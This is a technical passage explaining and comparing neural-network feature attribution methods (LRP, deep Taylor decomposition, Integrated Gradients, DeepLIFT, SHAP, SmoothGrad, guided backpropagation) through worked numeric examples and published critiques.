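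For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), the decomposition assigns the entire output to the constant 1 in front. Srinivas and Fleuret, who discuss a one-input version, consider this better than choosing a baseline, because the result doesn't depend on one. But the decomposition still assigns zero to both inputs, so it doesn't show how they affected the output.

Srinivas and Fleuret also argue that no heatmap can both account for the output and depend only on the network's local behavior. Near a given input, a ReLU network computes a linear function with one weight per feature and a constant. A heatmap has only one number per feature, so if it varies continuously with the weights and the constant, it cannot represent them all. In their example, a function equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are larger. Integrated Gradients with a zero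 baseline gives (10, 6) at (4, 4) and (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). Both pairs add up to the output, but the ranking flips, even though the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at both points. They find this counterintuitive. It is less surprising if the scores measure contribution, since the path from the baseline to (1.5, 1.5) lies mostly in the region where x₂ has the larger weight.

For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the terms into a heatmap called FullGrad. It adds up the absolute values of gradient times input and of the bias terms in each convolutional layer, after rescaling them and enlarging them to the size of the image. This map no longer sums to the output, and it omits the biases of fully connected layers. Srinivas and Fleuret tested it on VGG-16 by blackening the lowest-scoring pixels, which should barely change the output if the scores are accurate. The output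 changed less with FullGrad than with input gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions. They did not test LRP. Keeping the signs of the terms worked better for turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 but worse for the main tests, so the results depend partly on how the terms are combined.

### Other activation functions

Ancona and colleagues proved a more general version of the equivalence. They keep the weights of ordinary backpropagation but replace the derivative of each activation function φ with another factor. In the table, x̄ is the baseline and z̄ is the sum inside the neuron when the network receives the baseline. "Rescale" is the original version of DeepLIFT, which the next section explains.

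| Method | Factor at each activation function | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | φ′(z) | by x |
| LRP, epsilon rule with negligible ε | φ(z) / z | by x |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (φ(z) − φ(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | by x − x̄ |

A programmer can therefore compute all three with a library's gradient function by overriding the derivative of the activation function. The result applies to fully connected, convolutional and simple recurrent layers, but not to layers that multiply two activations, such as the gates of an LSTM (a type of recurrent network).

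With tanh, an S-shaped function through the origin, LRP provides information that the gradient does not. The LRP factor is the average slope between 0 and z. At z = 2, tanh has almost leveled off and its slope is only 0.07, but its value is 0.96, so the LRP factor is 0.96/2 = 0.48, nearly seven times as large as the slope. LRP therefore gives credit to inputs that pushed the neuron into its flat range.

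This interpretation fails if the function does not pass through the origin. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at z = 0, where its slope is 0.25. The LRP factor, which is the output divided by z, is about 50 at z = 0.01 and about −50 at z = −0.01, so two nearly identical inputs can get very large scores with opposite signs. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP produced no meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid or softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), and they suspected this unbounded ratio was the cause. The DeepLIFT factor is safer because it is the average slope between two points on the curve, and for a sigmoid that slope never exceeds 0.25.

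LRP and DeepLIFT agree if the baseline is zero, the network has no biases and φ(0) = 0, because every z̄ and φ(z̄) is then zero. The table shows the general pattern for a zero baseline, using the basic rule throughout and including biases in the rule's denominators.

| Network | Methods that agree |
|---|---|
| ReLU, no biases | All three |
| ReLU, with biases | Gradient times input and LRP |
| Tanh, no biases | LRP and DeepLIFT |
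| Tanh, with biases | None |
| Sigmoid or softplus | None |

LRP and DeepLIFT differ in the example with a bias. At the zero baseline, the sum inside h₂ is −1 and its activation is 0, so the DeepLIFT factor is (2 − 0)/(2 + 1) = 2/3, while the LRP factor is 1. DeepLIFT gives (6.67, −2.67), the same scores that LRP gives when the bias is left out of the denominator.

Changing DeepLIFT's baseline also makes their scores differ. In the original example without biases, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 1) changes DeepLIFT's scores from (6, −3) to (4, 0). The 4 is how much the output falls when x₁ becomes zero and x₂ stays the same. The basic LRP rule has no baseline, so it still gives (6, −3).

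### Deep Taylor decomposition

Most image classifiers use ReLU, so LRP provides little information beyond gradient times input unless it uses its gamma, alpha-beta or z-B rules, or a large ε. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) tried to derive such rules mathematically in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*.

Taylor decomposition starts from a root point, an input x̃ at which the output is zero. The output at x therefore equals the difference between the outputs at x and x̃, and a first-order Taylor expansion divides it among the inputs. Each input's share is its change from the root, xᵢ − x̃ᵢ, times the derivative at the root. For a photograph of a building, a good root point would be the same photograph with only the building blurred. Finding such a point for a whole network takes a slow search that can fail. The closest root may also differ from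 the photograph only by changes too small for a person to see.

Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this search by making a separate expansion for each neuron. Suppose that a neuron's relevance R equals its activation, and that the sum inside it, z = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ + b, is positive. Starting from the current activations a, move in a straight line along some direction v until the sum reaches zero. This happens at the root point

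ã = a − t·v, with t = z / Σₖ wₖvₖ

The derivative with respect to aᵢ is wᵢ, so neuron i receives

wᵢ(aᵢ − ãᵢ) = (wᵢvᵢ / Σₖ wₖvₖ) · R

The only remaining choice is the direction, and each direction gives a different propagation rule. For h₁ in the running example, the inputs are (2, 1), the weights are (2, −1) and the activation is 3. The z-B row again assumes inputs lie between 0 and 4.

| Direction v | Root point | Shares of x₁ and x₂ | Rule |
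|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the inputs | (0, 0) | 4 and −1 | Basic |
| (2, −1), the weights | (0.8, 1.6) | 2.4 and 0.6 | w² |
| (2, 0), inputs with positive weights | (0.5, 1) | 3 and 0 | Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 |
| (2, −3), away from the limits that minimize h₁ | (1.14, 2.29) | 1.71 and 1.29 | z-B |

All four root points bring the sum inside h₁ to zero. Montavon and colleagues chose among directions based on the values the inputs can take. If the inputs can take any value, the w² rule uses the nearest root. For hidden ReLU neurons, whose activations cannot be negative, they recommend the α = 1, β = 0 rule, which they call z⁺, because its root never contains negative activations. For pixels, the z-B rule keeps the root within the allowed range.

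These three rules never turn positive relevance negative. Montavon and colleagues call a heatmap "consistent" if its scores add up to the network's output and none are negative, but they acknowledge that giving the whole output to the first pixel would also be consistent. Ruling out negative scores also assumes that nothing in the image counts against the class. But when Ancona and colleagues removed pixels with negative scores from the input of a handwritten-digit classifier, its output rose.

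Montavon and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. With the w² and z-B rules, the relevance of the pixels added up to the network's output, while a Taylor expansion of the whole network at a nearby root left out a large part of the output. Most of the relevance fell on the correct digit, but this was also true of plain sensitivity scores. The experiment therefore confirmed that the rules conserve relevance, but didn't show that they divide it correctly among the pixels.

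Deeper networks require another assumption, because the relevance of a hidden neuron also depends on all the layers above it. The usual assumption is that Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ, where cⱼ is a positive constant. The constant cancels out of the formula, so the rules for one layer apply to every layer. In the equivalence proof, cⱼ was the gradient, which is constant until some ReLU switches on or off. With the z⁺ rule, cⱼ can change even when no ReLU switches. For example, if h₁ has relevance 3, x₁ receives all of it, so the coefficient of x₁ is 3 divided by its value of 2, or 1.5. Lowering x₂ from 1 to 0.5 raises h₁ to 3.5 and the coefficient to 1.75.

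### Can the theory justify the rules?

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that this theory does not justify trusting LRP, although some surveys had cited it as a reason to do so. For a ReLU network, a first-order expansion is reliable only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input, so that the gradient is constant between them. They prove that working one layer at a time does not enlarge this region, and they point out that the rules do not ensure that the root stays inside it.

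Sixt and Landgraf tested this on an untrained network with three layers of ten neurons and 1,000 random inputs. Every rule they tried placed some roots in a different region, and some of these roots left the network's output unchanged, so those roots could not explain it. One small network is enough to disprove a general guarantee, but it gives little evidence of how often the problem occurs in trained classifiers. They expect deeper networks to do worse because they can have many more regions.

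Even the origin may not be a valid root. Montavon and colleagues required biases to be zero or negative so that an input of zero would give an output of zero. The example with h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) meets this condition, but h₂ is inactive at (0, 0) and active at (2, 1), so the two points lie in different regions.

Sixt and Landgraf's main objection applies even when all the roots are valid. If the roots stay fixed while the input moves within its region, the decomposition reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and its root, plus whatever relevance remains at the root. With a root at zero and no relevance there, this is gradient times input. If the roots move with the input, their rate of movement affects the relevance of the layers below. The theory does not restrict this rate, so a suitable choice of roots can justify any heatmap. The theory therefore cannot explain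 why the directions used in the published rules are better than others, though the objection does not make these rules arbitrary, since they use only a few simple directions.

A defender of LRP could reply that its rules work well in practice. Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) tested LRP on a network that answers questions about artificial scenes in which the relevant objects are known. Heatmaps from the α = 1, β = 0 rule highlighted these objects particularly well. They suggested that an earlier criticism, that this rule ignores a network's later layers, might apply mainly to very deep networks.

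Sixt and Landgraf repeated the setup with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, and compared 1,000 heatmaps. Asking a different question changed which regions the heatmap highlighted, but explaining a wrong answer instead of the correct one made no visible difference. They attribute this to the network's design, which combines the question with the image features before the final layers. The heatmaps could therefore highlight the object the question was about without showing why the network answered "sphere" and not "cube", so good localization doesn't show that the rule explains a particular answer.

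Deep Taylor decomposition is still useful for understanding what a rule does at a single neuron, because the root point shows which input values the rule compares the current ones with. The limited range of pixel values is also a sensible reason to prefer the z-B rule in the first layer. But the theory offers no guarantee for the heatmap of a whole network, because the assumption that connects the layers does not generally hold.

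It also doesn't settle which rules to combine. Sixt and Landgraf note that the 2019 overview of LRP advises users to ask which kind of explanation people find most understandable, which is different from asking which is most accurate. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) says users should justify the rule they choose for each layer. For a ReLU network, the best justification would be evidence that the chosen rules predict the network's behavior better than gradient times input, which is simpler to compute and has no rules to choose.

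## What do Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley-based methods attribute?

Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley-based methods attribute the difference f(x) − f(x′) between the model's output at the input x and its output at a baseline x′, such as a black image. They divide this difference among the features of x. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference. Comparing x with a baseline avoids a problem with gradient times input, which gives both x₁ and x₂ a score of zero for the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1).

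With a baseline of (0, 0), the difference is 1, and all three approaches attribute 0.5 to each input. They compute this number in different ways, though, and their results differ for other functions.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way. The score of input i is

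IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the saturated function, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α). Both partial derivatives are 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 after that, so they average 0.5. Each input changes by 1, which gives scores of (0.5, 0.5). Completeness holds because adding up slope times distance along a path gives the total change in the function.

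In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

With 5 points, the attributions for the saturated function are (0.4, 0.4), which add up to 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points, they are (0.48, 0.48). Each point requires a forward and a backward pass, although a program can process many points in one batch. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct difference, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend comparing the total with f(x) − f(x′) and adding points if the two don't match.

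They chose the formula for its mathematical properties because they distrusted experimental tests. If removing the highest-scoring pixels lowers the output, the attribution may be good, or the network may simply be reacting to an unnatural image. Their axioms are:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) |
| Dummy | An input that never affects the output gets zero |
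| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines get equal scores |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores |

Integrating the gradient along any single path satisfies every axiom except symmetry, which only the straight-line path guarantees. However, Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that averages over several paths can also satisfy all five axioms. Shapley values are one such average, so Integrated Gradients is not the only method that satisfies them.

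Completeness also depends on the path. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note that Lerma and Lucas disproved the original claim in its general form. Problems can arise when the path runs along a kink in the function. For example, min(x₁, x₂) has no gradient anywhere on the line between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Most software uses a slope of 0 for a ReLU at zero, so it would return (1, 0) if the network computes x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and (0, 1) if it computes x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Such exact ties are common in hand-made test cases but rare in real photographs.

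In one of the original applications, the scores helped find an error in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Several atoms had identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), avoids the many gradient evaluations that Integrated Gradients requires. It runs the network once on the input and once on the baseline, and records how much each neuron's activation changes. It then computes multipliers. A multiplier is one neuron's contribution to the change in another, divided by the change in the first neuron. Multipliers combine according to the chain rule, so one backward pass yields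 all the scores.

In a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. For an activation function, the Rescale rule uses the average slope between the baseline and the input. In the saturated function, the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the input, while the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore −1/−2 = 0.5. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so their product is 1 and each input gets 0.5.

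The Rescale rule also avoids sudden jumps in scores. Consider ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, gradient times input gives x a score of 0. At x = 10.01, it gives x a score of 10.01 and leaves −10 for the bias, although the output has risen only to 0.01. With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both give x a score of 0.01 at this second point.

The rule works less well when the effect of one input depends on another. For example, a network can compute min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, the ReLU is 0 at both the input and the baseline, so its multiplier is 0 and the scores are (1, 0). Integrated Gradients gives the same scores, because x₁ is the smaller input along the whole path. Both methods give x₂ a score of 0 even though setting x₂ to zero would change the output from 1 to 0.

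Shrikumar and colleagues designed the RevealCancel rule for such cases. Starting from a neuron's sum at the baseline, z̄, it splits the change in the sum into a positive part Δ⁺ and a negative part Δ⁻, and measures the effect of each part both before and after adding the other:

Δy⁺ = ½[φ(z̄ + Δ⁺) − φ(z̄)] + ½[φ(z̄ + Δ⁺ + Δ⁻) − φ(z̄ + Δ⁻)]
Δy⁻ = ½[φ(z̄ + Δ⁻) − φ(z̄)] + ½[φ(z̄ + Δ⁺ + Δ⁻) − φ(z̄ + Δ⁺)]

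Here Δ⁺ = 1 comes from x₁ and Δ⁻ = −3 comes from x₂. Adding the 1 first raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 1, but adding it after the −3 has no effect, so Δy⁺ is the average, 0.5. By the same reasoning, Δy⁻ = −0.5. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from x₁, so x₁ gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and x₂ gets −(−0.5) = 0.5.

Shrikumar and colleagues erased up to 20% of the pixels of a handwritten digit to make a classifier see a different digit. Choosing the pixels by their RevealCancel scores worked better than using the gradient-based methods. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which the researchers took as a sign that saturation is uncommon on this dataset. They also tested a network that recognized artificial DNA sequences containing two short patterns at once. This task resembles the minimum function, and gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule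 all occasionally missed one of the patterns. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, and keeping the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers made the scores less noisy. The networks were small and the method's inventors ran the tests, so the results are better evidence that interacting inputs cause problems than that RevealCancel works on large models.

### Shapley values

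RevealCancel averages over two orders at a single neuron. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average over all possible orders of the inputs. Start with every input at its baseline, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the output. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all orders. Equivalently, for N inputs,

Shapleyⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

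The sum covers every set S of inputs that does not contain j, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values.

In the running example, the output is 0 at (0, 0), 6 at (2, 0), −1 at (0, 1) and 3 at (2, 1). If x₁ comes first, it adds 6 and x₂ then subtracts 3. If x₂ comes first, it subtracts 1 and x₁ then adds 4. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of (5, −2). Gradient times input gives (6, −3) instead, because it doesn't take account of (0, 1), where the first hidden neuron is off.

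The table compares the methods, always with a zero baseline.

| Method | Saturated function at (1, 1) | Saturated function at (2, 1) | Running example at (2, 1) | Minimum at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (6, −3) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.67, 0.33) | (6, −3) | (1, 0) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.67, 0.33) | (6, −3) | (1, 0) |
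| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.67, 0.33) | (5, −2) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (5, −2) | (0.5, 0.5) |

All of these scores except gradient times input add up to the change in output, so we can't use completeness to decide which is right. At (2, 1), either input alone saturates the function, which is a reason to credit them equally, but one could also argue for giving x₁ more credit because it changes twice as much. Sundararajan and colleagues likewise call the choice between the two answers for the minimum function somewhat subjective.

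*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied Shapley values to machine learning models under the name SHAP and proved that they are the only additive scores that satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every set of other features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this result assumes v(S) has already been chosen, and that the choice affects the scores.

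The main choice in Shapley-based methods is how to fill in the missing features. The marginal version draws them from the data without regard to the known features, while the conditional version draws values likely to occur alongside the known ones. Suppose that a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two are always equal in the data and average zero. For the input (1, 1), the marginal version gives the features scores of (1, 0). The conditional version gives (0.5, 0.5), because x₁ can be inferred from x₂. The marginal scores describe how the model computes its output, while the conditional scores describe how informative each feature is about that output. Bilodeau and colleagues note that Lundberg and Lee defined the conditional version, but that most software uses the marginal one because it is easier to compute.

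Exact Shapley values are impractical for images, since N inputs have 2^N subsets. Two approximations use gradients or similar backward passes:

- DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over many baselines, typically a sample of the training data.
- GradientSHAP picks a random baseline and a random point between it and the input, multiplies the gradient there by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and averages over many draws. Implementations often add noise to the input as well.

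Neither GradientSHAP nor DeepSHAP is guaranteed to approach the true Shapley values as the number of draws grows. In the running example, the Shapley values are (5, −2). With a single zero baseline and no noise, GradientSHAP converges to Integrated Gradients, which gives (6, −3). DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule also gives (6, −3).

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages gradients too, but over random points around the input instead of points on the way to a baseline:

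SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + noiseₖ)

With enough samples, the averaged gradient in SmoothGrad is the gradient of a smoothed function, whose value at each point is the average of f over the noise added to that point. SmoothGrad therefore measures sensitivity over a neighborhood of the input. It has no baseline, and its scores do not add up to the output or to any difference in output.

SmoothGrad solves saturation only if the noise reaches beyond the flat region. At (1, 1) in the saturated function, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost never does, so both scores stay at essentially zero. A standard deviation of 0.5 raises them to about 0.08, but more noise also moves more samples far from the original input. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noise can push pixels outside their valid range, and argues that these samples cause some of the graininess that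 remains in SmoothGrad's maps.

Smilkov and colleagues also applied SmoothGrad's averaging to Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, and found the resulting maps more visually coherent. The averaging does not remove the underlying method's limitations, so Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad still depends on the baseline.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Shapley values depend only on the function a network computes, a property called implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that every attribution method should have this property, because attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, regardless of how the network calculates that output. Training could also settle on either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and it would be undesirable for the explanation to depend on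 which.

They show that DeepLIFT and LRP lack the property by comparing two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both networks output 0. They therefore always have the same output. At (3, 1), this output is 1. Calculating the scores with a zero baseline gives:

| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
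|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP basic rule, bias left out of the denominator | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP basic rule, bias included | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

For LRP, the counterexample depends on how the code treats biases. With biases in the denominator, the basic rule equals gradient times input on ReLU networks, so it has the same invariance as the gradient. Other LRP rules don't have this invariance. For example, the gamma rule with γ = 1 and no biases in the denominator gives (1.2, −0.2) for f and (1.33, −0.33) for g.

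The failure comes from neurons with several inputs. When a nonlinear function combines two changes, there is more than one reasonable way to split the result between them, and the method splits it at different places in different networks. Sundararajan and colleagues instead blame the chain rule, which they say does not hold for differences between two distant points. But the formula they give involves a single chain of quantities, where the terms cancel and the rule does hold.

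How much this matters depends on the purpose. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that without the axiom, scores may carry information about the architecture. That is a drawback for someone who wants to know how a loan application affects a decision, but less of a problem for someone studying how a particular network reaches its decision, since any scores for hidden neurons must depend on the implementation.

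### Merging batch normalization before LRP

In practice, this problem commonly arises with batch normalization. During training, batch normalization rescales each neuron's sum using statistics from the current batch of examples. After training, it applies a fixed scaling and shift, turning a sum u into ku + c. If the layer before it computes u = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, a single layer with weights kwᵢ and bias kb + c produces the same values as the two together.

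LRP can give different scores depending on whether batch normalization is kept separate or merged into the preceding layer. Suppose a layer computes u = −2x₁ + x₂ and batch normalization multiplies this by −1. The result is 2x₁ − x₂, the sum inside h₁ in the running example. At (2, 1) it equals 3, and we can take the neuron's relevance to be 3 as well. If the layers stay separate, the α = 1, β = 0 rule passes all the relevance back to u. Only x₂ contributes positively to u, so the scores are (0, 3). In the merged layer, only x₁ contributes positively, so the scores are (3, 0).

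The answer after merging makes more sense, because x₁ raises the neuron and x₂ lowers it. Users therefore typically merge batch normalization into the neighboring linear layer before applying LRP. In the LRP library Zennit, tools that rearrange a model this way are called canonizers. The program should check that merging has not changed the model's outputs. A layer can be merged only if nothing nonlinear separates it from the batch normalization. Merging also does not make LRP implementation invariant in general, since most LRP rules still treat the networks f and g differently even though neither contains batch normalization.

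### Changing the baseline changes the answer

Integrated Gradients scores depend only on the function, the input and the baseline, but the user has to choose the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), the running example gets scores of (6, −3). With (0, 4), the output at the baseline is −4, so the method divides a difference of 7 between the inputs, and the scores become about (1.43, 5.57). The score for x₂ is now positive because its value of 1 gives a higher output than 4 would, but a lower one than 0 would.

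Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, show how easily such a change can happen by accident. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, keeping the weights and adjusting the first layer's biases to compensate. For corresponding images, the two networks have the same outputs and gradients. The heatmaps from the input gradient and guided backpropagation were also identical, but those from gradient times input, basic LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros differed.

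In the running example, if we subtract 1 from both inputs and adjust the biases, the input (2, 1) becomes (1, 0). The output is still 3 and the gradient is still (3, −3), but gradient times input changes from (6, −3) to (3, 0). Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline changes in the same way.

Zero represents the black background in the first encoding of the digits and the white pen strokes in the second. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros therefore compared the digit with an all-black image in the first encoding and an all-white image in the second. When Kindermans and colleagues used the lowest pixel value as the baseline instead, the heatmaps for the two encodings matched.

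Adding a pattern instead of a constant can break this baseline too. In one case, the pattern was chosen so that gradient times input would produce a drawing of a cat, and it was limited to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and basic LRP all showed a cat in their explanations of the digit. Among the attribution methods, only PatternAttribution did not, because it estimates its reference points from the data and so adjusts to the shift.

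Whether this experiment counts against Integrated Gradients depends on whether the baseline should change with the input. If the user adds the cat pattern to the baseline as well, the difference between input and baseline stays the same, and so do the scores. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) includes an axiom requiring scores to stay the same when someone shifts or stretches both the input and the baseline and adjusts the model to match. The experiment is therefore best read as a warning about default baselines, because a baseline of zeros means something different in each encoding. Gradient times input and basic LRP use a zero baseline without giving the user a choice.

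No baseline is correct in general. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word. The baseline should contain no signal because a photograph with tiny changes can also give an output near zero, and traces of that photograph could then appear in the heatmap. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking what you want to measure differences against. For DNA, they used either the average frequency of each letter or shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the scores over the copies.

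Networks have also never seen many of these baselines. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a model's response to a zero vector or random word may reflect how it extrapolates rather than what the missing word contributed. Their company, Guide Labs, trained the language model Steerling-8B to fill in randomly masked words. Because the model saw masks in place of words during training, the mask is a more defensible baseline for removing words, singly or in groups. It does not fully solve the problem for Integrated Gradients, whose path passes through blends of mask and word embeddings that do not occur in training.

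### An impossibility theorem

Even with a sensible baseline, people may wrongly infer from a positive score that increasing the feature would increase the output, or from a score of zero that the feature does not matter. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that neither inference is valid in general for methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP. They give the example of a clinical trial study that interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival.

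Here "linear" means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The baseline, which can be a single input or a distribution, must sometimes fall outside the neighborhood that the user is asking about. A black image meets this condition for most photographs.
- The set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behavior of interest near the input with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.

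Suppose a user applies a test to the attribution alone to distinguish two kinds of local behavior, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls. According to the theorem, the test's guaranteed rate of correct answers for one behavior cannot exceed its guaranteed rate of errors for the other, so its guarantees are no better than those of a coin toss.

The proof relies on the freedom to change a function far from the input. If only one feature matters, completeness forces its score to be f(x) minus the output at the baseline. Anyone can therefore adjust the score by changing the function near the baseline, without touching it near the input. For an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, consider

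A(x) = 0.5 + |x − 0.5|
B(x) = 1.5 − |x − 0.5|

Both functions equal 1 at the baseline and at the input, so every complete method gives x a score of 0. But near x = 1, A has slope 1 and B has slope −1, so the gradient distinguishes them.

The same example applies to DeepLIFT, whose scores also add up to the difference from the baseline. LRP is not complete in this sense, but any version that passes the whole output back to the input gives x a score of 1 for both functions.

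One could defend zero as the correct attribution, since these methods compare the input with a baseline, and replacing the input with the baseline leaves both outputs unchanged. The theorem is consistent with this defense, but it shows that an attribution relative to a distant baseline guarantees nothing about the effect of small changes near the input. This is a stronger form of the difference between contribution and sensitivity.

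The theorem covers the worst case over all possible models, and trained networks might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores could predict which way the output would change, or whether it was especially sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method was close to random guessing. Each image feature was a single pixel, though, so these results do not show how well heatmaps identify larger regions.

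Despite the theorem, all of these methods recover the behavior of a linear model. For sufficiently small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably distinguishes features that affect the output from those that barely do. For larger changes, the user can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs can show whether changing ten features by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. This test has no false positives and detects over 90% of real effects, provided that the output cannot change faster than the inputs. That is a lot of runs for ten features, and the worst-case number grows exponentially with the number of features.

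Later papers challenge the axiomatic approach on other grounds. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that the usual axioms are so restrictive that methods satisfying them produce similar scores. If so, agreement between two such methods is weak evidence that either is right. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when some features carry much the same information, no ranking of all the features can be faithful to each model and also stay the same after retraining, because equally accurate models can rely on different features from that group.

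## Do methods that alter the backward pass still explain the network?

Guided backpropagation and most LRP rules replace derivatives with other quantities during the backward pass. Their heatmaps often show clean outlines where a plain gradient map looks grainy. Researchers have tested whether these outlines reflect the network's decision or just the input image, but they disagree about what the tests prove.

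### Three rules for a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus introduced DeconvNet in 2014, and Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation the same year. Both methods send a signal backward from the chosen logit and differ from ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLUs. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) put the ReLU rules in a common form in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. In the table, z is the neuron's sum before the ReLU in the forward pass, and R is the signal arriving from the layer above.

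| Method | What passes back through the ReLU |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | R if z > 0, otherwise 0 |
| DeconvNet | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 |

In the running example at (2, 1), both hidden neurons are active and receive signals of 2 and −1. The gradient uses both signals and gives (3, −3). Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet drop the −1, so only the route through h₁ remains and both give (4, −2). At (0, 1), h₁ is inactive and the gradient is (−1, −1). Guided backpropagation gives (0, 0) because it also drops the negative signal to h₂. DeconvNet still gives (4, −2). In a network without max-pooling, its scores depend only on the weights, so they are the same for every input.

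Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues developed, keeps the true derivatives but reads them at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. The output of this layer is a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids that each show where the image contains some learned pattern. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the logit over each feature map Aᵏ to get a weight αₖ, then computes

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

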